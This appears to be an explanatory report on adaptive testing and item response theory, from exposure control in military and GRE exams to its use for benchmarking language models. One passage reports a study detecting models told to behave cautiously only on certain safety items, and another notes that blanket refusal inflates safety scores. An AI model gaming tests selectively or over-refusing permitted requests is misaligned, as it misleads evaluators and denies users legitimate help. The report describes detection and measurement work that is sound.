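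The problem continued despite the larger pools. In 2002, the GRE's operators returned to paper testing in four countries after answers appeared on the internet and scores there rose noticeably. CBS News expected the change to affect more than 55,000 students a year.

### Exposure control

Without countermeasures, an adaptive test is predictable. Everyone starts with the same ability estimate, so everyone gets the same first item and then one of only two second items. An early fix for the ASVAB drew the first item at random from the best five, the second from the best four, and so on. This made the order harder to predict, but the test still overused the best items.

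The military adopted a method that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985. It sets a maximum exposure rate r, the largest share of test-takers who should see any one item. Each item gets a number K between 0 and 1. When the algorithm selects an item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gives the item only if that number is at most K. Otherwise it sets the item aside for this test-taker and tries the next most informative one.

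To find the values of K, the developers simulate the test on a large group and count how often the algorithm selects each item. Then

K = r / P(selected) if P(selected) > r, and K = 1 otherwise.

With r = 1/3, an item that the algorithm selects for everyone gets K = 1/3. Two-thirds of test-takers then move on to the runner-up, which may push that item over the limit, so the developers must repeat the simulation with the new values. In the ASVAB's Paragraph Comprehension test, the most-used item initially went to 100% of simulated applicants. In the next rounds the maximum fell to 54%, 41% and 36%, and then stayed at about 35%.

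Exposure control reduces precision modestly. In simulations by Veldkamp and Verschoor, it increased the average error of the ability estimates by 2% to 5%, depending on test length. The increase was 5% at 20 items, and the test would need about two more items to offset it. The Defense Manpower Data Center found small losses of precision in arithmetic and more noticeable ones for average scorers in Paragraph Comprehension, but none at the extremes of ability.

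Extreme scorers lose nothing because the limit applies to the average over all test-takers. If only 5% of test-takers are strong enough to be given the hardest items, those items can go to all of them and still stay far below a limit of one-third. The strongest test-takers may therefore all see the same few questions, so a leak among them would be the most damaging.

Exposure control also slows casual leaks but does little against organized groups. In simulations of one ASVAB arithmetic form, each applicant got 15 of the 94 items in use, so the average item went to 16% of applicants. If every item had exactly that exposure, ten applicants would see about 82% of the items between them. The only lasting defense against systematic copying is to keep replacing the bank. The ASVAB makes this easier by including one unscored experimental item in each adaptive test, which provides the responses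 needed to calibrate new items without a separate trial.

### Content balancing

The algorithm selects items only by how much information they provide, so two equally able people may get quite different mixtures of topics. Their scores may not be comparable unless all the items measure one ability. The ASVAB's General Science test therefore alternates between life science and physical science, with a single chemistry question at the end, and picks the most informative item within each topic.

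Content balancing can make a test less precise when topics differ in difficulty. In the ASVAB's arithmetic bank, items based on everyday experience had an average difficulty of −2.37, compared with 0.30 for those based on schoolwork. Suppose a rule required half of each kind, and every item had the average difficulty for its kind and a discrimination of a = 1.5. For someone with an ability of 0.30, each everyday item would provide only 7% as much information as a well-matched one, and the standard error would be about 37% larger than if every item were well matched.

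For this reason, the military balanced content in only one of nine subjects, the one where a statistical analysis found distinct skills of similar difficulty. The bulletin criticizes the adaptive GRE for balancing content based on experts' judgments instead, because unnecessary content rules force the test to use less informative items.

### Why the chosen items look better than they are

An adaptive test treats the item parameters in its bank as exact, but they are estimates from a limited number of earlier test-takers. The algorithm tends to select items with high estimated discrimination because they appear to provide the most information. Some of these estimates are accurate, but others are too high because of calibration error, and selecting the highest estimates favors items with such errors. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance.

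Veldkamp and Verschoor describe a simulated bank of 100 identical items, each with a true discrimination of 1.4, whose estimates differ only because of calibration error. The ten items that look most informative appear to provide 20% more information than they really do.

Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect in simulations based on a real English grammar test. Their adaptive tests had 20 items, with item parameters estimated from either 500 or 1,000 simulated people. With 1,000 people, the estimates of test information were 12% to 24% too high over a broad middle range of ability. With 500, they were about 30% too high, and close to 40% in places. The overestimate was much smaller for tests made of randomly chosen items. A larger item bank increased the overestimate because the algorithm had more items with overestimated discrimination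 to choose from. With 788 items and 500 people, over 90% of the items given at some ability levels had overestimated discrimination.

The ability estimates were almost unbiased, but the reported standard error was wrong, which matters most when the test uses it to decide when to stop. If the information is overstated by 30%, a test that stops at a reported standard error of 0.316 has a true standard error of about 0.36, and its reliability is 0.87 instead of 0.90.

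Published claims that rely on calculated information may overstate the efficiency of adaptive tests in the same way. The Navy study avoids this problem because it compared recruits' actual scores from two sittings.

Exposure control helps somewhat, because it holds back the items that look best. Olea and colleagues usefully reduced the overstatement of precision, with no loss of accuracy, by picking items almost at random at first and giving information more weight as the test went on. Matching items on difficulty alone nearly eliminated the overstatement but made the ability estimates much less accurate. Veldkamp and Verschoor compared five remedies, including exposure control, and none produced smaller errors than the ordinary algorithm at any test length. The remedies can make the reported precision more realistic, but reducing the errors themselves requires better calibration. In the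 grammar simulations, increasing the calibration sample from 500 to 1,000 people cut the typical error in discrimination estimates from 0.25 to 0.19.

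## What adaptive testing has achieved with language models

Language models suit adaptive testing well. They don't tire, so researchers can give a model every item in the bank and then check how closely a short adaptive test reproduces the full result. Several teams have done this since 2025, mostly to make evaluation cheaper. Their tests use far fewer items, but there is much less evidence that they help with the strongest models.

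### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues' method, Fluid Benchmarking, applies the standard adaptive algorithm to models during pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers test a model many times during this phase to see whether the training is working. The model starts out guessing and gradually becomes competent, so no small fixed set of items suits it throughout.

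The team used six benchmarks: ARC Challenge (science questions), GSM8K, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), TruthfulQA and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They fitted a separate two-parameter IRT model for each benchmark, using the answers of 102 language models from a public leaderboard. They then followed six other models through pretraining, testing between 61 and 94 saved copies (checkpoints) of each. Four of these models have about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other two have 2.8 billion and 65 billion.

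Hofmann and colleagues compared testing methods on three measures:

- **Rank distance** measures validity. The result on one benchmark serves to predict the model's rank on another that is supposed to test the same capability, such as ARC Challenge and MMLU. The rank distance is the average number of places by which the prediction misses.
- **Total variation** measures how much the training curve jumps around. It adds up all the changes between successive checkpoints, ignoring their direction, and divides by the net change over the whole run.
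- **Monotonicity** is the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. It is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before.

With n checkpoints and scores x₁ to xₙ, the formula for total variation is

TV = n/(n − 1) · Σ |xₜ₊₁ − xₜ| / |xₙ − x₁|

TV is about 1 if a score climbs from 20 to 60 without falling, and about 10 if it makes the same net gain but moves 400 points in total.

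The table shows results with 50 items per benchmark. The middle column is for randomly chosen items scored with IRT, which separates the effect of the scoring from the effect of choosing items adaptively.

| Measure | Random items, percentage score | Random items, IRT score | Adaptive items, IRT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Total variation (lower is better) | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
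| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

IRT scoring accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in rank distance, while choosing items adaptively accounts for almost three-quarters of the improvement in the other two measures. With 500 items, choosing adaptively hardly affects rank distance (8.3, against 8.4 for random items with IRT scoring), but it cuts total variation from 10.9 to 4.9.

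Fifty adaptive items even did better than percentage scores on the full benchmarks, which had a rank distance of 9.1, a total variation of 23.8 and a monotonicity of 0.85. The gap in total variation probably exaggerates the benefit, because the formula divides by the net change and so gives very large values when a model's score barely changes during training. With 100 random items and percentage scores, total variation averaged 49.7 on MMLU and 3.8 on HellaSwag, so MMLU dominates the overall figure. Still, the adaptive method had the lowest total variation on all six benchmarks.

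Adaptive tests also included fewer faulty items, which tend to have low discrimination. 100-item tests drawn from MMLU contained an average of 0.75 mislabeled items with random selection and 0.01 with adaptive selection.

Fitting a separate IRT model to each benchmark mattered, because when the team estimated a single ability across all six, Amber-6.7B seemed to become more truthful during pretraining even though its TruthfulQA score was falling.

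Hofmann and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing delays saturation, which they measure by monotonicity, or how consistently a model's results improve during training. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, for example, its percentage score on HellaSwag fluctuated without a clear trend, while its estimated ability kept rising. This is useful to someone training a model, but the evidence is limited to smoother training curves, mostly for models with about 7 billion parameters. The study did not test whether the method can separate the most capable models available when they are tied at the top of a benchmark.

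### The dispute over variance

A year earlier, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) had warned in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* of a "false promise" of item response theory for language models. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values, so differences between the models are noise for anyone comparing training methods.

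They scored these models with tinyBenchmarks, which uses IRT to pick a fixed set of 100 items from each benchmark. The standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 points on the full HellaSwag to 2.06 on the short version, and from 0.80 to 1.80 on ARC Challenge. Monotonicity also fell. In a comparison of 70 models, the short tests reversed the order of up to 12% of pairs, and reversals were more common among the better models.

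Some of this noise comes from using fewer items, since the full HellaSwag has about 10,000. But Hofmann and colleagues found much the same problem when they compared tests of equal length. With about 100 items per benchmark, total variation was 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks, 19.8 for random items and 6.1 for their adaptive tests. They argue that the cause is giving every model the same items, not IRT itself.

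This is a good answer for training curves, but Hofmann and colleagues measured fluctuations within single training runs and did not compare runs with different seeds. Their results don't show whether adaptive tests also reduce the noise that most worried Madaan and colleagues.

### Short tests of finished models

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, tested models after training. Their system, ATLAS, stops testing a model when the standard error of its ability estimate reaches a target. For HellaSwag, they calibrated a bank of 5,600 items using answers from 3,467 models. At the strictest target, a standard error of 0.1, ATLAS used 41 items on average. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for estimates based on 100 random items.

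With a standard error of 0.1, normally distributed errors would have an average size of about 0.08, but the actual average was 0.157. The test was probably less precise than calculated, as was the case in the simulations of human tests.

The benefit also depends on whether the user wants an ability estimate or a percentage score. When Li and colleagues converted the ability estimates back into percentage scores, ATLAS's error on the full HellaSwag score averaged 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, the random items were slightly more accurate (2.1 points against 2.3), although ATLAS used only half as many.

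Zheng and colleagues ran their adaptive test on real models as well as in simulations. They used a secret bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese exam for medical students, calibrated on more than 40,000 students. Each of 38 language models took the full bank and also an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of 0.3. The adaptive tests averaged 37 items, and their ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. The average testing time fell from almost seven hours to about eight minutes.

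Most of that saving comes from stopping early, which a test with random items can do too. In the simulations, reaching a standard error of 0.316 took 58 items chosen adaptively or 89 chosen at random, so adaptive choice saved about a third. Most items in the bank are about equally difficult (the standard deviation of difficulty is 0.20), which limits how much adaptive choice can save.

The adaptive test also ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. This is surprisingly good for a standard error of 0.3, and less believable than the high correlation. The top two models, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Pro, were only 0.01 apart on the full bank, so a short test should reverse them nearly half the time. Several other adjacent pairs in the ranking were just as close.

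Adaptive tests of safety benchmarks work in the same way, except that a safe response counts as a right answer. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks. On three of these, ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight. A likely reason is that the full score is an average over all items, which a random sample represents better than an adaptive test that concentrates on items close to the model's level.

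Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues report larger savings in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Where a short test could reach a rank correlation above 0.9 with the full benchmark, it cut the cost of testing by at least 80%, and by up to 99.7% on AIR-Bench 2024, a large safety benchmark. They also found that ability estimates separate models whose raw safety scores cluster at the maximum. Separating these models comes closer to solving saturation than smoothing a training curve does, but it works only while the models still respond differently to some items.

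### Tasks without right or wrong answers

Translations and summaries usually get a score between 0 and 1 instead of a right-or-wrong mark. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to such scores. They kept the logistic curve, but it now gives the expected score μ instead of the probability of a right answer. Actual scores vary around μ according to a normal distribution with variance

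σ² = k · μ(1 − μ)

Here k is the noise level, which the researchers estimate separately for each combination of dataset and scoring method. When k = 1, the variance is the same as for an answer marked right or wrong. The algorithm treats an item as most informative when the expected score is 0.5, so it can choose items as before.

The method ranks several models at once and uses most of its items to compare pairs of models whose order is still uncertain. Balkır and colleagues tested it on nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, using about 2% of the items. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with those from the full datasets, meaning about 88% of pairs were in the same order. The correlation was 0.62 (81% of pairs) with randomly chosen items and 0.71 (about 86%) with a fixed set of highly discriminating items. The adaptive method and the fixed set each did best on four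 of the nine combinations.

Adaptive item selection helped more with unfamiliar model families. When the researchers calibrated on three families and ranked one model from each of three others, the correlation was 0.76 for adaptive items and 0.63 for the fixed set. On TruthfulQA, the fixed set ranked the new models in nearly reverse order. Three models are a small sample, but they illustrate the risk of using the same items for every model. Calibration also takes substantial resources upfront. The researchers estimate that adaptive testing saves resources overall only after about 70 model evaluations on the same dataset.

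### Models stronger than the item bank

Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method effectively gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that no calibration model solved. A new model stronger than every calibration model soon reaches these items, and the test cannot measure its ability accurately because it treats them all as equally hard.

Suppose the unsolved items all have discrimination a = 1.5. Some have a true difficulty of 4 and others 7, but calibration assigns 4 to all of them. A model with a true ability of 5.5 would solve about 90% of the easier items and 10% of the harder ones. A long test using only the easier items would estimate its ability at about 5.5, while one using only the harder items would estimate it at about 2.5. Adding items would make each estimate look more precise but wouldn't correct the error, which comes from the wrong difficulty values.

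Some researchers, including Li and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, remove the items that every model failed. This makes the calibration more stable but discards items that may be needed to test stronger models. Madaan and colleagues set aside the best 14 of their 70 models and calculated each item's discrimination among the other 56. Some items that all 56 weaker models failed were informative about the best 14. Other items separated the weaker models well but could not separate the best 14, which all answered them correctly.

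The medical test is a real case of an item bank that is too easy. The hardest item has a difficulty of 1.44, while the two best models have abilities of about 2.25 on the full bank. o1 got 90% of its adaptive items right, instead of the intended 50% or so. It needed 73 items to reach the target precision, while models near the middle of the scale needed 23. The adaptive test also rated each of the seven strongest models 0.12 to 0.26 higher than the full bank did.

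### Recalibration and generated questions

Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the IRT model regularly with answers from newer language models. Li and colleagues tested ATLAS without such updates, calibrating ARC on models released before May 2024 and then measuring later ones. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random instead of by date. The increase is moderate, but most of the later models were probably no stronger than the best earlier ones, so the result is weak evidence of how large the error would be for a model that surpasses all the earlier ones.

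Recalibration also reduces the savings, because the new models have to answer every question in the bank. There may not be enough new models to do it. According to *BayesAME* (2026), reliable IRT estimates take hundreds or even thousands of models, and only a handful are at the frontier at any time. If those few already solve every question, recalibration cannot help, and the bank needs harder questions.

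In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict a question's difficulty from its text, so that they could add questions without collecting answers to each one. A language model turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula converts those into a difficulty. They call this amortized calibration because it spreads the work of training the predictor over all future questions. Across 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties accounted for models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated from the answers.

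They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write questions at a requested difficulty. During training, the model received a higher reward the closer a question's predicted difficulty came to the target. In use, it writes 64 candidate questions and keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. On the test set, the questions missed the target by only 0.15 on average.

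That figure does not show how hard the questions are for real models, because the same predictor trained the generator, chose among its candidates and measured the result. In a separate experiment, 35 models answered generated questions in the style of AIR-Bench. For the eight models held out of calibration, ability estimates from the generated and original questions had a correlation of 0.81. The generated questions therefore seem to test something similar to the originals, but eight models is a small sample, and the comparison does not check whether each question had the requested difficulty.

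The approach is least certain for questions harder than any existing ones, which are the questions most needed to test frontier models. Truong and colleagues excluded questions that all their models got right or all got wrong, so the predictor was not trained on any unsolved questions and would have to extrapolate to them. In a subject like math, the generator would also need to supply correct answers to questions that the best models cannot solve.

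### Leaks from public item banks

Adaptive testing offers little protection against contamination when the question bank is public, and it can make a leak more damaging. Truong and colleagues have built adaptive testing into HELM, a widely used evaluation framework from Stanford, and published the difficulties of the questions in 22 of its datasets. Li and colleagues have also released their calibrated question banks. Publishing this material lets others check and reuse the work, but it also lets anyone calculate which questions the test is likely to give a model of a particular ability.

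Memorizing 41 of the 5,600 items in the HellaSwag bank could add at most 0.7 percentage points to a model's score on the whole bank, but those 41 could make up much of an adaptive test if they were the ones the test tends to select. Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could optimize for predictably chosen items, and suggest periodically recalibrating the items and updating the bank.

ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative, which makes its choices less predictable. No item appeared in more than 12% of its tests, and the overlap between tests was 11% to 23%, depending on the benchmark. Exposure control like this helps protect a secret item bank, but it doesn't help when developers can download all the items.

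Adaptive testing helps keep a question bank secret. Running the full medical bank on a commercial model sends all 2,815 questions to the company that operates it, while the adaptive test sends about 37. But as with people, the strongest models probably get many of the same questions.

IRT might also help to detect leaks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic, which flags answer patterns that are improbable for the estimated ability, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. They told models to be extra cautious on a safety test, either throughout or only on certain items. With the threshold set to flag 10% of normal models, the statistic flagged at least 80% of the models that were cautious only on certain items, but only 35% of those that were cautious throughout. A leak of some items could produce similarly improbable patterns, though the researchers did not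 test for that, while a leak of the whole bank would still look like higher ability.

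## How far item response estimates can be trusted when the test-takers are AI models

Calibrating test items requires many test-takers. Large human exams have them, and the Chinese medical exam, for example, had many times more students than questions. But AI benchmarks usually have more items than test-takers. A benchmark may have thousands of items but results from only a few dozen or a few hundred models. Many of these models also descend from the same base models, and their abilities tend to form clusters instead of the bell curve that standard estimation methods often assume.

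### Too few models for so many items

More items make a model's ability estimate more precise, while more models make the item parameter estimates more precise. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found in simulations that the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items for abilities, and of the number of models for item parameters. A benchmark with 10,000 items and 30 models can therefore give precise ability estimates but very rough item parameters.

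The table shows approximate standard errors for an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. The calculation uses Fisher information and assumes that abilities are normally distributed and known without error, so real standard errors would be larger.

| Models | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
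| 100 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With 30 models, this item's estimated discrimination could easily be 0.9 or 2.1. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the second estimate would make the item look more than five times as informative as the first. Estimates for hard items are even less reliable. In a random sample of 30 models from a normal distribution, fewer than one on average has an ability above 2, which leaves almost no models to calibrate the items that a test of frontier models needs most.

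Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied these problems in 18,000 simulated conditions. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated answers under three IRT models. They compared four estimation tools: one uses marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of abilities; one uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters; one uses variational inference, a faster approximation; and one trains neural networks to produce the parameters.

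Classical estimators could become impractical on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle the size sometimes gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Bulut (2026) notes in *Model or Scaffold?* that the study's 30 test-takers were too few to recover the item parameters well.

Fits to real answers have the same problem. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried a two-parameter fit with 15 models, far fewer than the 200 test-takers it cites as the classical recommendation. The fit did not converge, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. A one-parameter fit converged and preserved the models' ranking.

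Even with a larger group, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination estimates were unstable when they split their models into two halves and calibrated each separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. This capitalization on chance also affects human tests. With priors that discourage extreme values, the items kept 68% and 76%.

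Difficulty estimates become very stable when there are enough models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrated all 14,042 MMLU questions on two separate groups of 500 models, and the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.992. But these were open-weight models from a public leaderboard, and far fewer than 500 frontier models exist, so the comparison can't be repeated with them at that scale.

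According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues advise researchers to simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether they can recover its parameters. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes the steps. The researcher calculates the probability of each right answer from the fitted parameters, draws a new set of answers at random, refits the model and compares the new parameters with the old ones on a common scale. If they match poorly, the data are too limited to support conclusions about individual items. A good match is less conclusive, because the simulated answers are generated from the IRT model and real answers may not follow it.

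It therefore also helps to check the real answers. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) looks for models that solve nearly all or almost none of the items, and for items that nearly all models solve or fail. It also ranks models by success rate and items by solve rate, and measures how often the answers depart from that order.

### Models with common ancestors

A thousand models that share base models and training data provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones. Suppose they form 100 groups of 10, and the errors of models in the same group have a correlation of 0.5. The standard formula for clustered samples then gives an effective sample size of 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182 independent models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reduced this problem by using 114 models, no two of which had patterns of right and wrong answers that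 correlated at 0.8 or more.

An item can also be harder for one family of models than for another of the same ability. Testing experts call this differential item functioning and check for it to find unfair exam questions. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for it in five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks. They kept the half of the items that depended least on family, preserved the mix of topics and difficulty, and ranked the models again. The ranked models came from different publishers than the models used to select the items.

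The overall rankings changed little, with Kendall correlations of 0.90 to 0.95, but the order of models with close scores was much less stable. On MMLU, 41% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other switched places, compared with about 16% when the researchers kept a random half of the items instead. The share that switched was also higher than with a random half on three other benchmarks, by 17 to 29 percentage points, but not on WinoGrande.

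Close pairs within a family also switched order about 10 points more often than with random halves, so family differences explain only part of the effect. A family difference isn't necessarily unfair, since one family may really be better at what an item tests. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. Still, when two models from different families are less than a point apart, their order may depend mostly on which items the benchmark contains.

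### One ability or several

The usual item response models give each test-taker a single ability score. This is a reasonable approximation for AI models, because those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

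Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single ability leaves out, using principal components, which are weighted sums of benchmark scores chosen to account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounts for about half the variance and gives similar positive weights to its main benchmarks, so it looks like general capability. The second gives positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights to some visual tests and very hard math. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

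The evidence for this second component is modest, because it is only borderline significant and the analysis filled in missing scores using similar models. Epoch AI considers two explanations for why the first component is so large. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability drives performance on all kinds of tasks. In the "contingent" explanation, developers work on many unrelated skills at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. If that explanation is right, a single scale works well only while developers keep improving all these skills together.

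A single score fits safety benchmarks worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each of their eight benchmarks and found that one common factor explained 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with a test that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more requests of every kind. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The analysis used 134 models, and the researchers say they cannot clearly decide between two and three factors.

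One benchmark can also measure several abilities. Takayama and Shimizu found that the first principal component explained 64% of the variance on MMLU's high school psychology questions, 12.7 times as much as the second component. On the abstract algebra questions, it explained 26%, only 1.7 times as much as the second.

Models with different strengths can get the same ability estimate. Suppose half the items on a test are coding and half are math, all with difficulty 2 and discrimination 1.5. Model A has an ability of 3 in coding and 1 in math, while model B has the reverse. Each solves 82% of the items in its strong subject and 18% in its weak one, or 50% overall. Both get an estimated ability of 2, the same as a model with an ability of 2 in both subjects. If 70% of the items were coding instead, A's estimate would be about 2.35 and B's 1.65, although neither model has changed.

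Epoch AI acknowledges that its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, may give a low score to a highly specialized model that is very capable in its own domain. A single scale is even less suited to comparing models with people, because most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern.

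IRT can give each test-taker several abilities. With two, the formula becomes

p = logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − h)

where a₁ and a₂ are the weights of the two abilities on an item and h sets how hard it is. This version allows a strong ability to make up for a weak one. The price is that many combinations of abilities and weights predict exactly the same answers, so researchers need extra assumptions to choose among them. When most models have taken only a few of the tests, those assumptions can strongly affect the result.

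### Model or scaffold

On coding benchmarks, the test-taker is often not a model alone but an agent. It consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and decides when it may try again. A leaderboard gives the pair one score. Bulut separated the two by splitting ability into three parts:

θ = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect

The pair effect covers whatever the first two cannot explain, such as a scaffold that suits one model particularly well. The data came from public results on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that agents do in a computer terminal.

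| Data | Model's share of ability variance | Scaffold's share | Pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is the least reliable, because 93 of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified appear with only one scaffold. If a model and a scaffold always appear together, no statistical method can separate their effects. The second row uses only runs where every model appears with at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. That leaves ten of each, so the model's share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%. Terminal-Bench has much more overlap between models and scaffolds, and it provides the best evidence that the model matters most.

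Even on Terminal-Bench, the scaffold can determine the order of similar models. Its effect there has a standard deviation of 0.47 ability units, so moving from an average scaffold to one a standard deviation better would raise the chance of success on a task from 50% to about 62%. The model's share is so large partly because the leaderboard includes models of very different strength.

The pair effect is small on average but can be large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result on SWE-bench Verified, 53%, with EPAM's agent, while GPT-4o scored 26% with that agent and 38% to 39% with two other scaffolds. Some of the pair effect comes from differences between runs rather than from interaction between model and scaffold. Repeated runs with the same labels differed more than measurement error allows, perhaps because teams had updated the scaffold or allowed more attempts. Data errors can also inflate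 the effect. Including two SWE-bench runs with faulty result files would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67.

These results describe the runs that teams chose to submit, so they don't establish what would happen if someone switched scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench, Bulut could still predict the success rate of a model and scaffold pair with an average error of 4.1 points when both had appeared in other runs. Using the average of the model's other runs was almost as accurate, with an error of 4.9 points.

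### Finding bad items

When an item's answer key is wrong, stronger models often do worse on it than weaker ones. The item's curve then slopes downward, which means its discrimination parameter, a, is negative. Many IRT programs allow only positive values of a, so they give such an item a value near zero.

But low discrimination alone doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong. Takayama and Shimizu estimated zero discrimination for 121 of MMLU's 270 high school mathematics questions. These were among the hardest questions for the models in their data, so many models may have been guessing.

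Of the 200 items that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* ranked as most suspicious, 95% were mislabeled. When items were ranked by low discrimination in a two-parameter model, the figure was 72.5%. A simpler rule, based on how often the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key, reached 91.5%, so most of the benefit does not require IRT.

Wrong labels can also help reveal contamination. In the same audit, most reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers, agreed with about 38% of the detected wrong labels, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78%. It may have seen the test items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

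*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied IRT to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Its method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate each model's ability and another to estimate each item's parameters in the four-parameter IRT model. No benchmark did well on every measure. GPQA Diamond, for example, ranked first for Fisher information but last for discrimination. Even on the harder benchmarks, some items had difficulties of only about 1, while the best models had abilities above 3.

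Zhou and colleagues used only 12 models, so they had to estimate four parameters for each item from 12 right-or-wrong answers. They report that their method predicted held-out answers with 80% accuracy, against about 72% for traditional IRT fits. They also found perfect agreement between the model rankings from two halves of the test set, compared with a Kendall correlation of 0.97 for most of the traditional methods. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so a correlation of 0.97 means that one pair switched places. Four of the models were deliberately weaker, which makes them easy to tell from the rest.

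Refitting the method on random subsets of the items gave fairly consistent item parameters, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95. But these fits used the same 12 models, so they don't show whether 12 other models would give similar values. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) points out that the original method reports no uncertainty for its estimates, and adds a way to calculate that uncertainty after training. Averages over thousands of items are more credible than the parameters of any one item. The finding that many items are too easy for the best models also fits other evidence of saturation.

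### Probabilities instead of right or wrong

Researchers can get more information from a small number of models by recording how much probability each gives to the correct option. Right-or-wrong scoring gives the same mark to a model that chooses the correct option with a probability of 0.95 and one that chooses it with a probability of 0.40.

Takayama and Shimizu put these probabilities directly into the two-parameter model. The scoring equation keeps its form, with the probability q in place of the mark u:

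Σ aⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ) = 0

If the probability q has the same average as the mark, it can't vary more than the mark and usually varies less. In simulations that started with 100 models with ordinary marks, adding 50 models with probabilities gave slightly more precise estimates of the item parameters than adding 100 more with marks. The size of this gain depends on how much the probabilities vary, which the researchers chose rather than measured in real models. Adding models with ordinary marks to a group that already had probabilities could make the estimates worse at first, because the method gave the noisier marks equal weight.

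A bigger problem with real data is that probabilities and marks may have different averages. A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct option on every question has an average probability of 60% but an accuracy of 100%. Takayama and Shimizu combined probabilities from one MMLU leaderboard with right-or-wrong marks from another. For the 22 models on both, ability estimates tended to be higher from the marks than from the probabilities. The leaderboards also used different prompts, but much of the gap in average scores disappeared when the researchers converted the probabilities into marks by treating each model's most likely option as its answer.

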